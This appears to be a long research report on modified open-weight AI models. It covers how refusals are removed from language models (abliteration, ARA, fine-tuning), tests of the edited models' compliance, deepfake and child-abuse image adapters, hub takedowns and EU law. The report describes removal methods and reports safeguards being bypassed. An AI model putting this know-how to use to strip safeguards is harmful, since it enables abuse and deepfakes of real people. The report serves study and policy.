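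The two Composer models show that modifications above the threshold exist, but not how common they are. A company that trains on this scale doesn't need to publish the weights, so hub records can't be used to count these modifications. Cursor may also soon stop modifying open-weight models. Robinson wrote that it would train its own models from scratch in future, and the company says it is now doing so with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute.

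Exceeding the threshold doesn't settle a company's legal position, because the guidelines aren't binding, the Commission still looks at each case, and the Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the Act. A modifier who becomes a provider has to document the modification and its new training data, but not the whole model. If the original already counted as a systemic-risk model, the modifier must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks.

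The main weakness of a compute threshold for protecting safeguards is that it misses the changes that need the least compute. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) warns that such thresholds can miss small amounts of fine-tuning that remove safeguards, and that a developer can stop just below the limit. Lowering the threshold would not help much, because a limit low enough to catch a 40-minute LoRA run would also catch almost everyone who fine-tunes a model, and would still miss direct edits.

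The Commission's underlying test is broader than its compute threshold. Removing the refusals from a very capable model could arguably change its systemic risk significantly, however little compute that took. But the Act covers models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, even free ones, so many hobbyists who publish uncensored models may fall outside it.

### What makers leave out

Disclosure of training data is getting worse across Hugging Face as a whole. *Economies of Open Intelligence* found that 79.3 percent of downloads in 2022 went to models whose developers disclosed available training data, and that the share had fallen to 39 percent by 2025. These figures cover original models as well as derivatives, and part of the drop reflects changes in which models are popular. The decline also affects modifiers, because even someone who lists every example in their own dataset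 may not know what the original model learned.

Nobody seems to have counted how many makers of uncensored models report how much compute they use. The documented cases come mostly from organised groups that publish technical reports and want credit for them. Hobbyists have little reason to record a short run. Documented runs therefore probably use much more compute than typical ones, and averaging them would overestimate how much an ordinary modifier uses.

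A missing description of the data is harder to interpret. Some makers may not disclose a harmful dataset to avoid complaints, since Hugging Face acts on uncensored models mainly when users report them. Others advertise such data because it attracts users. Many probably don't bother to write a model card, and their data could be of any kind.

Companies have commercial reasons to disclose little, so the largest modifications can be as poorly documented as the smallest. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists the additional training data for Composer 2.5 as undisclosed. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* reports that Cursor's post announcing Composer 2 on 19 March 2026 didn't mention Kimi. Users asked what the model was based on, and Cursor confirmed the next day that it was Kimi. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss". Moonshot said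 that Cursor had used Kimi under an authorised commercial arrangement. Composer took more computing power than Kimi itself, but Kimi K2.5's family tree on Hugging Face doesn't list it because it is available only through Cursor's own products.

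## Modified image models

Modified image generators are mostly small files that hobbyists make at home and publish for anyone to download, unlike Composer, which is huge and never appeared on a hub. Most image generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. To make a new picture, the model starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the user's description. The first Stable Diffusion models, released in 2022, had about one billion parameters. Flux, a newer family from Black Forest Labs, has about 12 billion, which is still small compared with the leading language models.

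Diffusion models grew from under 1 percent to about 20 percent of Hugging Face downloads within a year of Stable Diffusion's release, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence*. Many of the hobbyists who began adapting them wanted to reproduce particular artistic styles.

### Adapters that add a style, subject or person

Most people who modify an image generator want to add something, such as a drawing style, a product or a face. A LoRA adapter suits this because the change is narrow and the original model can already draw everything else. The user loads the adapter alongside the original model and often types a trigger word, chosen by the adapter's maker, in the prompt to produce the added style or subject.

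Civitai, a hub for image models, also trains adapters for its users. *Customization under Fire* (2026) cites a figure of 868,069 adapters a month from a case study by the cloud company Runpod. At that rate, Civitai's users would make as many adapters in four months as Hugging Face has models of every kind. Runpod sells computing power, so it has a reason to advertise large numbers. Many of these adapters may also never be published.

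Most image models made for harmful purposes are also adapters. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) searched eight hubs, used GPT-5 to sort the results, and found 23,947 image models whose makers advertised them for something that at least one hub prohibits or restricts. About 95 percent were adapters, and fewer than 1 percent of the models with a known method were merges. The definition of a harmful purpose here is broad. Although 76 percent of the models involved sexual content or nudity, 38 percent infringed intellectual property, for example by reproducing a cartoon character. The total also counts each version of a model, and each copy on another hub, separately.

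Few of these makers had refusals to remove, because most image generators were never trained to refuse and simply turn the description they receive into a picture. Developers have instead left explicit pictures out of the training data or attached a separate filter. People who run the model themselves can remove the filter, as they can with language models.

Wang and colleagues gave 34 harmful prompts to 170 of the modified models and to the 18 models on which these were based. Another AI model scored the images for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The base models averaged 3.07, while the modified models averaged 3.12 across all the prompts and 3.42 on prompts that matched their advertised purpose. So the base models could already produce most of what these prompts asked for, and modification mainly made the images more harmful within a model's speciality. But several popular "base" models are themselves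 community derivatives of Stable Diffusion, so 3.07 may overstate how harmful the developers' own releases were.

Models that edit existing pictures often have little protection either. The nonprofit AI Forensics used plain words to prompt nine leading editing models on Hugging Face to undress a woman in an AI-generated picture. Seven did so, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* (2026).

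### Models of identifiable people

A deepfake is a synthetic picture or video of a real person that looks authentic. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) of the Oxford Internet Institute investigated how many deepfake models anyone could download. Civitai let makers label their models "Celebrity", and nearly all of these were for making realistic pictures of a particular person. The researchers collected the records of every model with this label up to December 2024.

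They found 34,439 models with 14.9 million downloads in total, an average of about 430 each. Eighty percent had a LoRA tag. The 2,804 uploaders published 12 models each on average, but half published only one, and a single user published 975. Some of the people depicted were not celebrities in the usual sense. More than 1,000 models had an Instagram tag, and one depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 followers there.

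Makers' labels can be missing or wrong, so the researchers also classified a second set of models by hand. They searched Civitai and Hugging Face for Stable Diffusion and Flux derivatives, left out those with few downloads, and read the names and descriptions of the remaining 15,349. Nearly 2,100 were made to generate pictures of identifiable people, and 96 percent of these depicted women. Models of identifiable people made up 7 percent of the Stable Diffusion derivatives and 29 percent of the Flux derivatives. Flux came out in August 2024, and by that December, 44 percent of the month's new Flux adapters on Civitai depicted a real person.

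These adapters take little data or computing power to make. Some of the most popular used around 200 pictures of the person, but many makers reported using as few as 20. According to one tutorial, training can produce results in 15 minutes on a high-end gaming graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Hawkins and colleagues took these figures from makers and tutorials and did not train any adapters themselves, so the 15-minute figure may be optimistic, but a hobbyist could manage even several hours of training.

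The study has weaker evidence about what people did with the models. About 15 percent of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "sexy", but only 0.2 percent had the tag "nude". Civitai prohibited sexual pictures of real people, so makers had good reason to avoid explicit tags. The researchers generated no pictures for ethical reasons, and they couldn't see what users generated on their own computers. They think the public models are a small part of the total.

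### Fine-tuned models in child abuse material

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material and gets it removed, has better evidence of harm. The IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that in 2025 its analysts judged 8,029 AI-generated images and videos to be realistic depictions of child sexual abuse. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 in 2024. Girls appeared in 97 percent of the images where analysts recorded the child's sex.

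*AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that IWF identified 6,310 such images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. The 40 percent in the title compares six months with twelve, and the monthly rate was 2.8 times as high. British children also made 420 reports in those six months of sexual images of themselves that they believed somebody had faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026). Some of those fakes may have been made with ordinary editing software rather than AI.

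These totals don't show how much of the material came from modified open-weight models, because offenders also use ready-made apps. More direct evidence comes from a dark web forum that IWF examined in December 2025, where 202 models were available. Some reproduced the likenesses of identified abuse victims, and others reproduced child actors and young athletes. IWF calls open models offenders' "tool of choice" because they run offline with no moderation. On some forums, offenders warn each other against cloud services, which might keep records that identify them.

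One survivor, whom IWF calls Olivia, was abused between the ages of three and eight and is now in her twenties. IWF has found freely downloadable adapters that offenders trained on images of her abuse. Offenders can therefore make new images of her indefinitely.

When an adapter is made to depict a real person, the target is known from the start, even if nobody can count the pictures it produced. Evidence about uncensored language models seldom identifies a victim, because neither counting these models nor testing them in a laboratory can show whom a particular model harmed.

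Abliterating a language model unlocks what it could already do, but training an adapter on pictures of a private individual gives an image model an ability it didn't have, because its original training data contained few or no pictures of that person. Protecting refusals would not prevent this. Filtering the training data is also less effective here than for dangerous biology, because photographs of a person are often on that person's own social media accounts. Wang and colleagues found 16 models whose makers said they had taken their training pictures from such accounts.

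### Removals by hubs and pressure from payment companies

Hugging Face's rules already prohibited content published without the consent of the people it represents. Civitai banned sexual pictures of real people but not models that could make them, so a model's maker only had to keep the example pictures non-sexual. Civitai was stricter about children. Hawkins and colleagues found no models there for photorealistic pictures of minors, and the site reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for abuse material.

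Civitai tightened its content rules on 23 April 2025. In May it banned models of real people altogether, after new regulations and pressure from payment processors, according to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025). The Oxford Internet Institute welcomed the decision in *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* (2025) and expected all the models in its study to disappear from the site.

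Many of the banned models remained available on other sites. *Video Deepfake Abuse* describes a coordinated effort to save more than 5,000 of them and upload them again to Hugging Face. Wang and colleagues found that an archive site with no content policy received a surge of copies from Civitai on 24 April, the day after the first rule change. They suggest that developers were moving to a more tolerant platform, but bulk copying by a few people seems more likely, since so many copies appeared on one day and every archived model in the study came from another hub. Twelve percent of the models in their study were still accessible after the original hub had banned them.

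*From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) found the same pattern on 4chan, an anonymous forum. Adapters for specific people made up about 60 percent of the fine-tuned sexual image models that users shared there. Nearly all the links led to one archive, and 63 percent of the models on it had been deleted from their original site at least once but could still be downloaded.

The effect of the new rules on production is less clear. Wang and colleagues count 451 new models on Civitai in April 2025 and 446 in May, which suggests that the April rules had little immediate effect. These figures can't be used to measure the effect of the ban on depicting real people, because Civitai announced it late in May and only 4 percent of the models in the study depicted a real person. Models that Civitai deleted before the researchers searched are probably missing from the counts.

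The ban appears to have made such models harder to find. Wang and colleagues found only 935 models of real people across all eight hubs, compared with more than 34,000 on Civitai alone before the ban. The two studies searched in different ways, so the true drop may be much smaller. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) reports a brief rise in the sharing of models and related files on 4chan in July and August 2025, and considers displacement from Civitai a possible cause. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) concludes that deepfake pornography persists despite such shocks.

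Payment companies can put pressure on a hub, but they have less influence over individual makers, most of whom earned little from Civitai. Tips for all the "Celebrity" models came to about $1,500. The site also let users offer rewards for requested work. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) found that most of these requests were for LoRA adapters, which can be reused long after the buyer has paid. Other makers sell through outside websites. Wang and colleagues traced one operation that had 668 models on three platforms and had completed 914 commissions.

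As with uncensored language models, Hugging Face has mostly acted after complaints. In July 2025 the news site Transformer sent the company links to models for sexual deepfakes of celebrities. Hugging Face removed some of the models but didn't ban the most prolific users, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. In June 2026 Transformer found a user with more than a dozen adapters for nude deepfakes of political figures, including sitting members of Congress. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* also reports that most of the accounts from the earlier investigation still existed, but some or all of their content was gone.

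Hugging Face has more control over Spaces, applications that run on its own cloud, than over downloaded models, because users can't remove a filter from a Space. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) reports that only 3 percent of the Spaces it audited showed any sign of checking their output. It also reports that 73 percent of the requests it monitored were sexual, and that 83 percent of those were attempts to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. In 6.7 percent the target was a minor.

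### The EU ban on nudification

Laws against sexual deepfakes have mostly covered making or sharing the pictures. Transformer noted in June 2026 that neither Britain nor the United States had a ban in force on distributing the tools used to make them, though Britain had passed one.

Since 2 December 2026, an amendment to the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems placed on the EU market to create non-consensual intimate content or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers systems that lack reasonable safety measures against such use (Law Society of Ireland, *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps*, 2026). This second provision could affect general image editors that undress people on request, even if their developers never advertised them for it.

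It is less clear how the ban applies to adapters. An adapter can't produce a picture without the original model, so regulators may have to decide whether an adapter file hosted on a hub is an AI system. AI Forensics calls the ban a step forward but says its wording may be too narrow to cover every kind of harm.

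## Tests of community-modified models

Makers of uncensored language models usually promise that the model answers requests the original refused and is otherwise as good as before. The first promise is mostly true, though many modified models still refuse some requests. The second is true of most models researchers have measured, but a few edits seriously damaged the model.

### Compliance before and after modification

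*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj) tested 20 modified models and five unmodified ones on 50 unsafe requests. The modified models complied with 80.0 percent on average and the unmodified ones with 19.2 percent. One unmodified model, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen that DeepSeek had trained further, complied with 39 percent, while the other four averaged about 14 percent. Compliance rose most for harmful instructions, such as designing a phishing message, from almost zero to more than 75 percent. It rose least for biased or stereotyped content, perhaps because people who modify models care less about permitting it.

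Size had no clear effect. A model with 14 billion parameters ranked sixth, ahead of many larger ones, and a copy quantized to 5 bits ranked second. But this is a weak test, because the selection favoured the largest recent model in each family, so differences in size are mixed up with differences between families. Fifty requests also give an imprecise score for any one model. The standard error of a compliance rate p measured on n requests is:

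√(p(1 − p) ÷ n) = √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.057

A score of 80 percent therefore has a margin of about 11 points either way. The 61-point gap between the two groups is much too large to be due to chance, but the ranking of individual models could easily change with different requests.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* covers more models, 84 that Lin and colleagues had classified as uncensored and 22 that they had classified as having safeguards. They gave each model 55 harmful prompts. The uncensored models answered 69.3 percent of the prompts and the others 23.1 percent. Forty-eight of the models were a random sample of derivatives, twelve for each of four methods. The rest were those derivatives' parents, so the researchers could compare models before and after modification. GPT-4o scored the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5.

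| Method | Compliance, parents (%) | Compliance, modified (%) | Harmfulness, parents | Harmfulness, modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training or fine-tuning | 20.6 | 77.6 | 1.71 | 4.43 |
| Abliteration | 12.5 | 68.0 | 1.52 | 4.32 |
| Merging | 62.5 | 65.8 | 3.83 | 4.03 |
| Compression | 71.9 | 68.1 | 4.47 | 4.39 |

Fine-tuning raised compliance by 57 points and abliteration by 56, so neither was clearly more effective. Merging and compression changed little because people had mostly applied them to models that were already uncensored. A merged model's compliance tends to fall between that of its parents. In one case, parents that complied with 85 and 47 percent of the prompts produced a merge that complied with 58 percent. One exception is the most compliant model in Sokhansanj's test, a merge that refused less than a parent in the same test.

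The 3.8-point drop after quantization amounts to 25 of 660 answers, too few to show that quantization restores refusals. The table also does not show whether quantization weakens the refusals of an ordinary chat model, because the quantized models in the sample were uncensored ones.

### Refusals that remain and abilities lost

Abliteration works much better on some models than on others. In the 2025 comparison of abliteration tools, Young ran Heretic on eight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and then gave each 100 harmful requests. Zephyr refused 2 requests, while StableLM 2 refused 54. Zephyr may have refused few requests even before abliteration, because its training data had no built-in alignment.

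Young also measured how much each edit changed the model's predictions on harmless prompts, using a quantity called KL divergence:

D = sum over possible next words of P × log(P ÷ Q)

P is the probability the original model gives a word, and Q is the probability the edited model gives it. The divergence, D, is zero if the edit changes no probabilities. If only two words are possible and the edit changes their probabilities from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.4, D is 0.8 × log(0.8 ÷ 0.6) + 0.2 × log(0.2 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.09 with natural logarithms.

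The eight models had divergences between 0.04 and 1.65. The models that changed most also tended to keep the most refusals (a correlation of 0.87). In some models, refusal seems to be harder to separate from the model's other behavior.

The largest losses were in arithmetic. Yi-1.5-9B solved 70.9 percent of a set of school maths problems before Heretic edited it and 52.1 percent afterwards, while its score on a general knowledge test fell by only 1.6 points. Maths problems need several correct steps in a row, so a small disturbance to the model can spoil the final answer. Two faster tools hardly affected Yi's maths, leaving scores of 72.4 and 70.5 percent. However, Young's main comparison gives refusal counts only for Heretic, so the faster tools may have done less damage partly because they removed fewer refusals. Heretic also barely affected the maths score of a Mistral model, so such a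 large drop isn't inevitable.

### Older and newer releases

Developers could in principle train newer models so that refusals are harder to remove. Weidmann, Heretic's developer, reported that ordinary abliteration increasingly fails on the latest models. Weidmann's alternative, arbitrary-rank ablation (ARA), changes the weights so that the model processes harmful requests more like harmless ones, without looking for a refusal direction.

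*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) tested this claim on five pairs of models, each an older and a newer release from the same developer. Young edited every model with several direction-based methods and with ARA, then gave it 972 harmful requests not used to make the edit. WildGuard, a language model trained to recognise refusals, classified the answers. The table shows the newer model's refusal rate minus the older model's, in percentage points.

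| Pair | Before editing | After direction-based edits (average) | After ARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B and Gemma-4-31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo-2-32B and Olmo-3.1-32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral-Small-2409 and Mistral-Small-3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3.5-4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

Refusals became harder to remove in some cases but not others. In the OLMo pair, direction-based edits left far more refusals in the newer model than in the older one, while ARA did not, which fits Weidmann's account. In the larger Qwen pair, however, ARA lost more of its effect than direction-based edits did. The newer Mistral model refused more often than its predecessor before editing, but about as rarely afterwards.

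Most of these differences are uncertain because Heretic's search for the best edit is partly random. Young repeated it for the two small Qwen models, and the share of refused requests changed by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2. The second run also eliminated the 14.2-point difference after ARA. From these repeats, Young estimated a standard deviation of 9.2 points for one edited model. The difference between two models that were each edited once then has a standard deviation of:

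√(9.2² + 9.2²) ≈ 13 points

If random variation is the same for all models, a difference must exceed about 26 points to stand out clearly. The Qwen result for ARA exceeds that threshold, and the Gemma result barely does. The data are equally consistent with random variation being smaller for models that refuse almost everything or almost nothing, and in that case neither result stands out. Among the larger pairs in the table, only the OLMo increase after direction-based edits stands out under both assumptions.

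The choice of requests can also reverse the result. Gemma's overall increase of 4.7 points after direction-based edits combines a rise of 49.3 points on 200 requests for malicious code with a fall of 6.8 points on the other 772 requests.

The choice of method also affects how many refusals remain. The simplest edit did not lower Gemma-4-31B's refusal rate, which was 89.3 percent before the edit and 90.1 percent after. ARA reduced the same model's rate to 0.6 percent, so the simplest edit's failure is not evidence that Gemma's refusals are hard to remove.

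Young's figures may also overstate how well the newer models resist. Of eight abliterated models that other people had published, four refused fewer requests than Young's best version of the same original. One public version of Qwen3.8-27B refused 1.4 percent of the requests, compared with 14.0 percent for Young's best. The average benchmark scores of these four models were within a point of the originals'. Their makers may have accepted larger changes to the model or spent longer searching.

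Other makers' claims are harder to confirm. According to one model card, a version of Qwen3.8-27B edited with ARA refused none of 100 test requests. Young made two attempts with the same default settings, and the resulting models still refused 59 and 63 requests. A public ARA version of the model refused 26.4 percent of Young's larger set of requests.

The damage to other abilities was usually small. Across Young's 42 main edited models, the average score on five benchmarks changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points. Another variant, adjusted for a feature of Gemma's architecture, reduced the refusals of Gemma-4-31B by another 20 points but lowered its average score by 21.4 points. Its score on one programming test fell by 53 points. This edit had met Young's limit on KL divergence for the first word of an answer. A model can evidently begin its answers normally and still go wrong later, so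 a low divergence on a model card is poor evidence that the model still works well.

### How researchers count refusals

The studies define compliance differently, so compliance rates of 80.0 percent in one and 69.3 percent in another don't show that the first set of models was less restricted. Sokhansanj counted partial answers as compliance, and counted errors and nonsense as refusals. Lin and colleagues counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as compliance, even if it was vague or useless.

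Keyword counts can also overstate refusals, because an edited model may warn that something is illegal and then explain how to do it. In Young's 2025 comparison, keyword matching classified 72.2 percent of 900 answers as non-refusals, while a separate classifier put the figure at 95.7 percent. For the eight public models in the 2026 study, 22.9 percent of answers contained a refusal phrase, but WildGuard classified only 6.4 percent as refusals.

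Researchers often measure agreement between two ways of labelling answers with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how much two judges agree beyond what chance would produce. If they agree on 80 percent of answers and would agree on 50 percent by chance, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. In Young's 2026 study, the kappa between keyword counting and WildGuard was 0.73 for unedited models but about 0.4 for edited ones. Keyword counting was therefore less reliable for edited models, even though people use it to advertise them.

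Model judges vary too. Sokhansanj labelled 300 answers by hand and compared five possible judges with those labels. GPT-5 matched the labels on whether the model had complied in 99.7 percent of cases, while Llama 3.3 70B matched them in only 68.3 percent. Sokhansanj was the only labeller and also wrote the definitions, so GPT-5's score shows that it applied those definitions consistently, but other people might label the same answers differently. Young's 2026 study had no human check. Its second model judge mostly agreed with WildGuard, but both could have made the same mistakes.

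Tests also make a modified model look more successful than it is when the requests resemble those its maker used. Heretic chooses its final edit by results on a fixed set of requests, so some of its success on those requests is luck. When Young compared methods on new requests, the one that had looked best during the search was still the best in only 7 of 12 cases. Sokhansanj wrote new requests with DeepSeek R1's help to avoid this problem. Young mostly used public collections, and 44 of the 972 requests matched or nearly matched ones in the dataset used to make the edits. Without those 44, two small differences between older and newer models were no longer statistically significant, but the large differences remained.

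### What abliteration leaves in place

Some people choose uncensored versions of Chinese models to avoid political censorship as well as safety refusals. Ko (2026), in *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, tested whether this works for questions about Taiwan and the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. Ko is a member of Taiwan's parliament and so not a neutral party, but the method allows a direct comparison of two original models, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, with a community abliteration of each.

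Ko showed the models pairs of opposing statements, one consistent with the position of the Republic of China (Taiwan's official name) and one with that of the People's Republic of China. The score for a pair is:

d = probability of "yes" to the Taiwanese statement − probability of "yes" to the Beijing statement

If a model agrees with the first statement 70 percent of the time and with the second 40 percent of the time, d is 0.3. The average of d over all the pairs ranges from −1, if the model always sides with Beijing, to +1, if it always sides with Taipei. The subtraction matters because abliteration can make a model say "yes" more often to everything.

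That is mostly what happened to Bolt, whose scores changed by no more than 0.06. The script used for the question had a much larger effect. The original Bolt scored +0.58 in the Traditional characters used in Taiwan and +0.05 when a program converted the same sentences to the Simplified characters used in mainland China. Ko found that Simplified web text about Taiwan used Beijing's terms 3.7 times as often as Traditional text did, which suggests the bias comes from training data. Statements about other countries showed no such gap.

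Abliteration changed Qwen more, removing every refusal to discuss 1989 and raising its scores by 0.21 to 0.34. But the edited model still agreed, in English and in both Chinese scripts, that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic. A four-sentence system prompt then raised its scores to between +0.93 and +0.97, so it could take the other side when told to but didn't by default.

The test covered only two pairs of heavily quantized models, and other edits might shift political views more. Still, the result is unsurprising for a method that targets refusals and adds no new information about Taiwan or any other subject. Users who assume that an uncensored model's answer is unbiased may be misled more easily than users who see a refusal.

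### Compliance and competence

Most tests of uncensored models measure only whether the model agrees to a request. A model that agrees to write malware may still write malware that doesn't run. Sokhansanj concludes that people can make models comply without making them less capable. The evidence is that only 0.6 percent of the modified models' responses were errors and 2.6 percent were nonsense, but neither category would include an answer that was fluent and wrong.

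Not every non-refusal is harmful. In the larger pairs in Young's 2026 study, a second classifier judged 75.1 percent of the edited models' non-refusals to be harmful. The rest may have been evasive, harmless or too vague to matter. About two thirds of the non-refusals from all 42 models hit the study's length limit before finishing, so nobody knows how useful the complete answers would have been.

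Young summarises two studies that measured competence directly. David and Gervais found that removing a refusal direction raised unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 on a scale up to 1, while the score on a security task rose only from 0.46 to 0.50. Carleo and colleagues asked abliterated programming models to insert vulnerabilities into code. The models complied, but smaller ones succeeded less often. A modified model's size may therefore affect whether its help works much more than whether it agrees to help. If so, the 8-billion-parameter models that dominate the counts are less dangerous for demanding tasks than their compliance rates suggest.

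Removing refusals matters more when the original model is very capable. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, tested Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3 for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai. They found that the model can build complete software exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw) without human help. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit for a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release because of such abilities, succeeded in 56.

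This ability came from the developer, not from anyone who modified the model. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). On a harder test that required taking full control of a program's execution, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4 percent of tasks and its predecessor, GLM-5.2, in none. Removing every refusal from GLM-5.2 would probably not have closed that gap.

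According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai said it had trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and had added systems to screen requests. But Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests, and they consider the safeguards too weak to limit misuse meaningfully. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards, possibly in part because of filters on Anthropic's servers.

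Vonk puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200, compared with a few dollars to abliterate a small model. A criminal group could easily afford this, and would get a model that complies with requests to build exploits and sometimes succeeds.

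## How uncensored models spread and where they are used

Hugging Face hosts uncensored language models from about a thousand known makers and has recorded tens of millions of downloads of them, so most people who use these models probably had no part in making them. Typically one person removes the refusals, another converts the result into files that run on a home computer, and users or app developers download those files. Hugging Face's records document the making and converting fairly well. Use is harder to observe because the models run on people's own machines, and evidence of it comes mainly from published code, advertisements and forum posts.

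### Producers and redistributors

10a Labs separates producers, who remove a model's refusals, from redistributors, who repackage models that others have uncensored. It found at least 1,055 producers and 1,011 redistributors. Only 24 percent of the producers also repackage models, so about 250 accounts do both and roughly 1,800 take part altogether.

Many accounts produce uncensored models, but redistribution is much more concentrated. Of the producers, 61 percent published only one uncensored model, and the 22 most active accounts made 31 percent of the originals. Three accounts published 52 percent of the 8,164 repackaged copies, and the largest alone published 36 percent. The owner of the third-largest account claims to belong to the same team as the largest account's owner, so one group may have published 40 percent.

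Automation probably explains much of this. Converting a finished model is routine and takes a program minutes or less, so one account can convert thousands. The largest redistributor uses a semi-automated process and takes public requests, which have filled about 3,000 discussions, so its output partly reflects what users ask for. 10a Labs saw no sign that producers and redistributors coordinate, and they don't need to, because the producers' models are public.

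Many of these accounts also convert ordinary models. The third-largest has published more than 26,000 models, of which 364, or about 1.4 percent, are uncensored. 10a Labs puts this share at 6 percent, which doesn't match its own counts, so its figure of 80 percent for the largest account may also be unreliable. Another leading redistributor is a community of about 4,000 members that converts models for Apple computers. Banning accounts like these from Hugging Face would also remove files that many people use for harmless purposes.

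Originals have an average of 2.4 copies each, but the number varies widely. Other accounts made roughly 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 originals, or about nine each. Everybody else's originals averaged fewer than two, and many may have none.

Downloads are about as concentrated as copies. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* recorded 43.1 million downloads of uncensored models from 1,303 accounts. The top five accounts received 60.6 percent of the downloads, the top ten 76.8 percent and the top twenty 85.8 percent. The paper's abstract gives the 60.6 percent figure for the top 5 percent of accounts, but the results section gives it for the top five. The account with the most repositories received 21.5 percent of all the downloads. It also leads 10a Labs' list of redistributors, so many users get their uncensored model from an account that only repackaged it.

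The total of 43.1 million downloads is modest, since a single ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million at the time. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* gives a much higher average of 15,461 downloads per model, which implies a total of about 179 million, but roughly 40 percent of those downloads went to the seven unmodified releases from Mistral AI and EleutherAI.

Interest seems to have grown since then. In July 2026 the security company ThreatDown reported that more than 6,000 models with labels such as "abliterated" and "uncensored" had 22 million downloads in 30 days, half of Sokhansanj's all-time total. The two counts used different searches, and a few automated systems can produce millions of downloads, so the number of users may have grown much less than downloads.

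### Why copies outlast originals

A quantized copy contains a complete set of weights, so it runs without anything from the original's repository, though its page may name the original as its parent. If the maker or Hugging Face deletes the original, the copy stays online under the redistributor's account, and everyone who has downloaded either version keeps it.

Adapters are an exception, because they need the original weights. But those weights often come from a developer's official release, which few developers withdraw, and abliterated models usually circulate as complete models anyway.

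Copies also spread to other sites. Lin and colleagues found 3,826 of their 11,598 models, or 33 percent, on at least one of five other hubs. OpenCSG had 2,473 of them and the Chinese hub ModelScope had 1,670. The researchers matched models by name and author. Their broad definition of "uncensored" includes official releases that any hub would want to carry, so the share among deliberately modified models could be quite different. Sokhansanj notes that the Chinese government regulates access to uncensored models on ModelScope, so some may be harder to obtain there.

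Uncensored models also spread through Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. Ollama has its own registry, from which a user can install a model with one command. Deleting a repository on Hugging Face does not remove copies from that registry.

One of the largest redistributors disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its 936 repackaged models, some time after 10a Labs collected its survey data. Those models made up 11 percent of the copies in the survey. 10a Labs writes that copies of them persist elsewhere, but doesn't say how many, or whether Hugging Face or the owner removed the account. Users could probably replace most of the lost files, because the originals came from other people's accounts.

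10a Labs calls redistribution the narrowest point in the supply, where acting against a few accounts would affect more models than acting against many producers. This is probably true in the short term. App developers rarely use a model until somebody has converted it, and a hub could remove half of the copies by closing three accounts. But redistributors are easy to replace. Hugging Face offers a service that converts models to GGUF, and anyone can run the same software at home.

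To make a model hard to obtain, a hub would need to remove the original and its copies together, then watch for new uploads. Comparing files would catch exact duplicates but miss a new quantization, because its stored weights are different numbers. The hub could instead check whether the weights are approximately the same, as researchers do when they check a model's declared parent, but this would take much more computing power.

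Taking down uncensored models also does not remove the tools used to make them. Weidmann, Heretic's developer, is working to keep the program available even if platforms such as Hugging Face remove abliterated models, according to NPR.

### What Hugging Face forbids and removes

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Stokel-Walker points out that someone who removes a model's safeguards hasn't necessarily designed it for those purposes. An uncensored model will often write malware on request, but its maker can say it was built to answer questions of any kind. Moderators can usually judge a model's purpose only from its name and description, so a blandly described model is much less likely to be removed.

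ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, an archived record of the rules, quotes one clause that goes further. It requires users to take "appropriate steps" before an upload to minimise the risk that people could use it to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. The clause concerns what a model could do, whatever its maker intended, so read strictly it could cover most uncensored chat models. But ConductAtlas classes it as a rule for Australian users, so it may not bind everyone, and the quoted text doesn't say which steps are enough.

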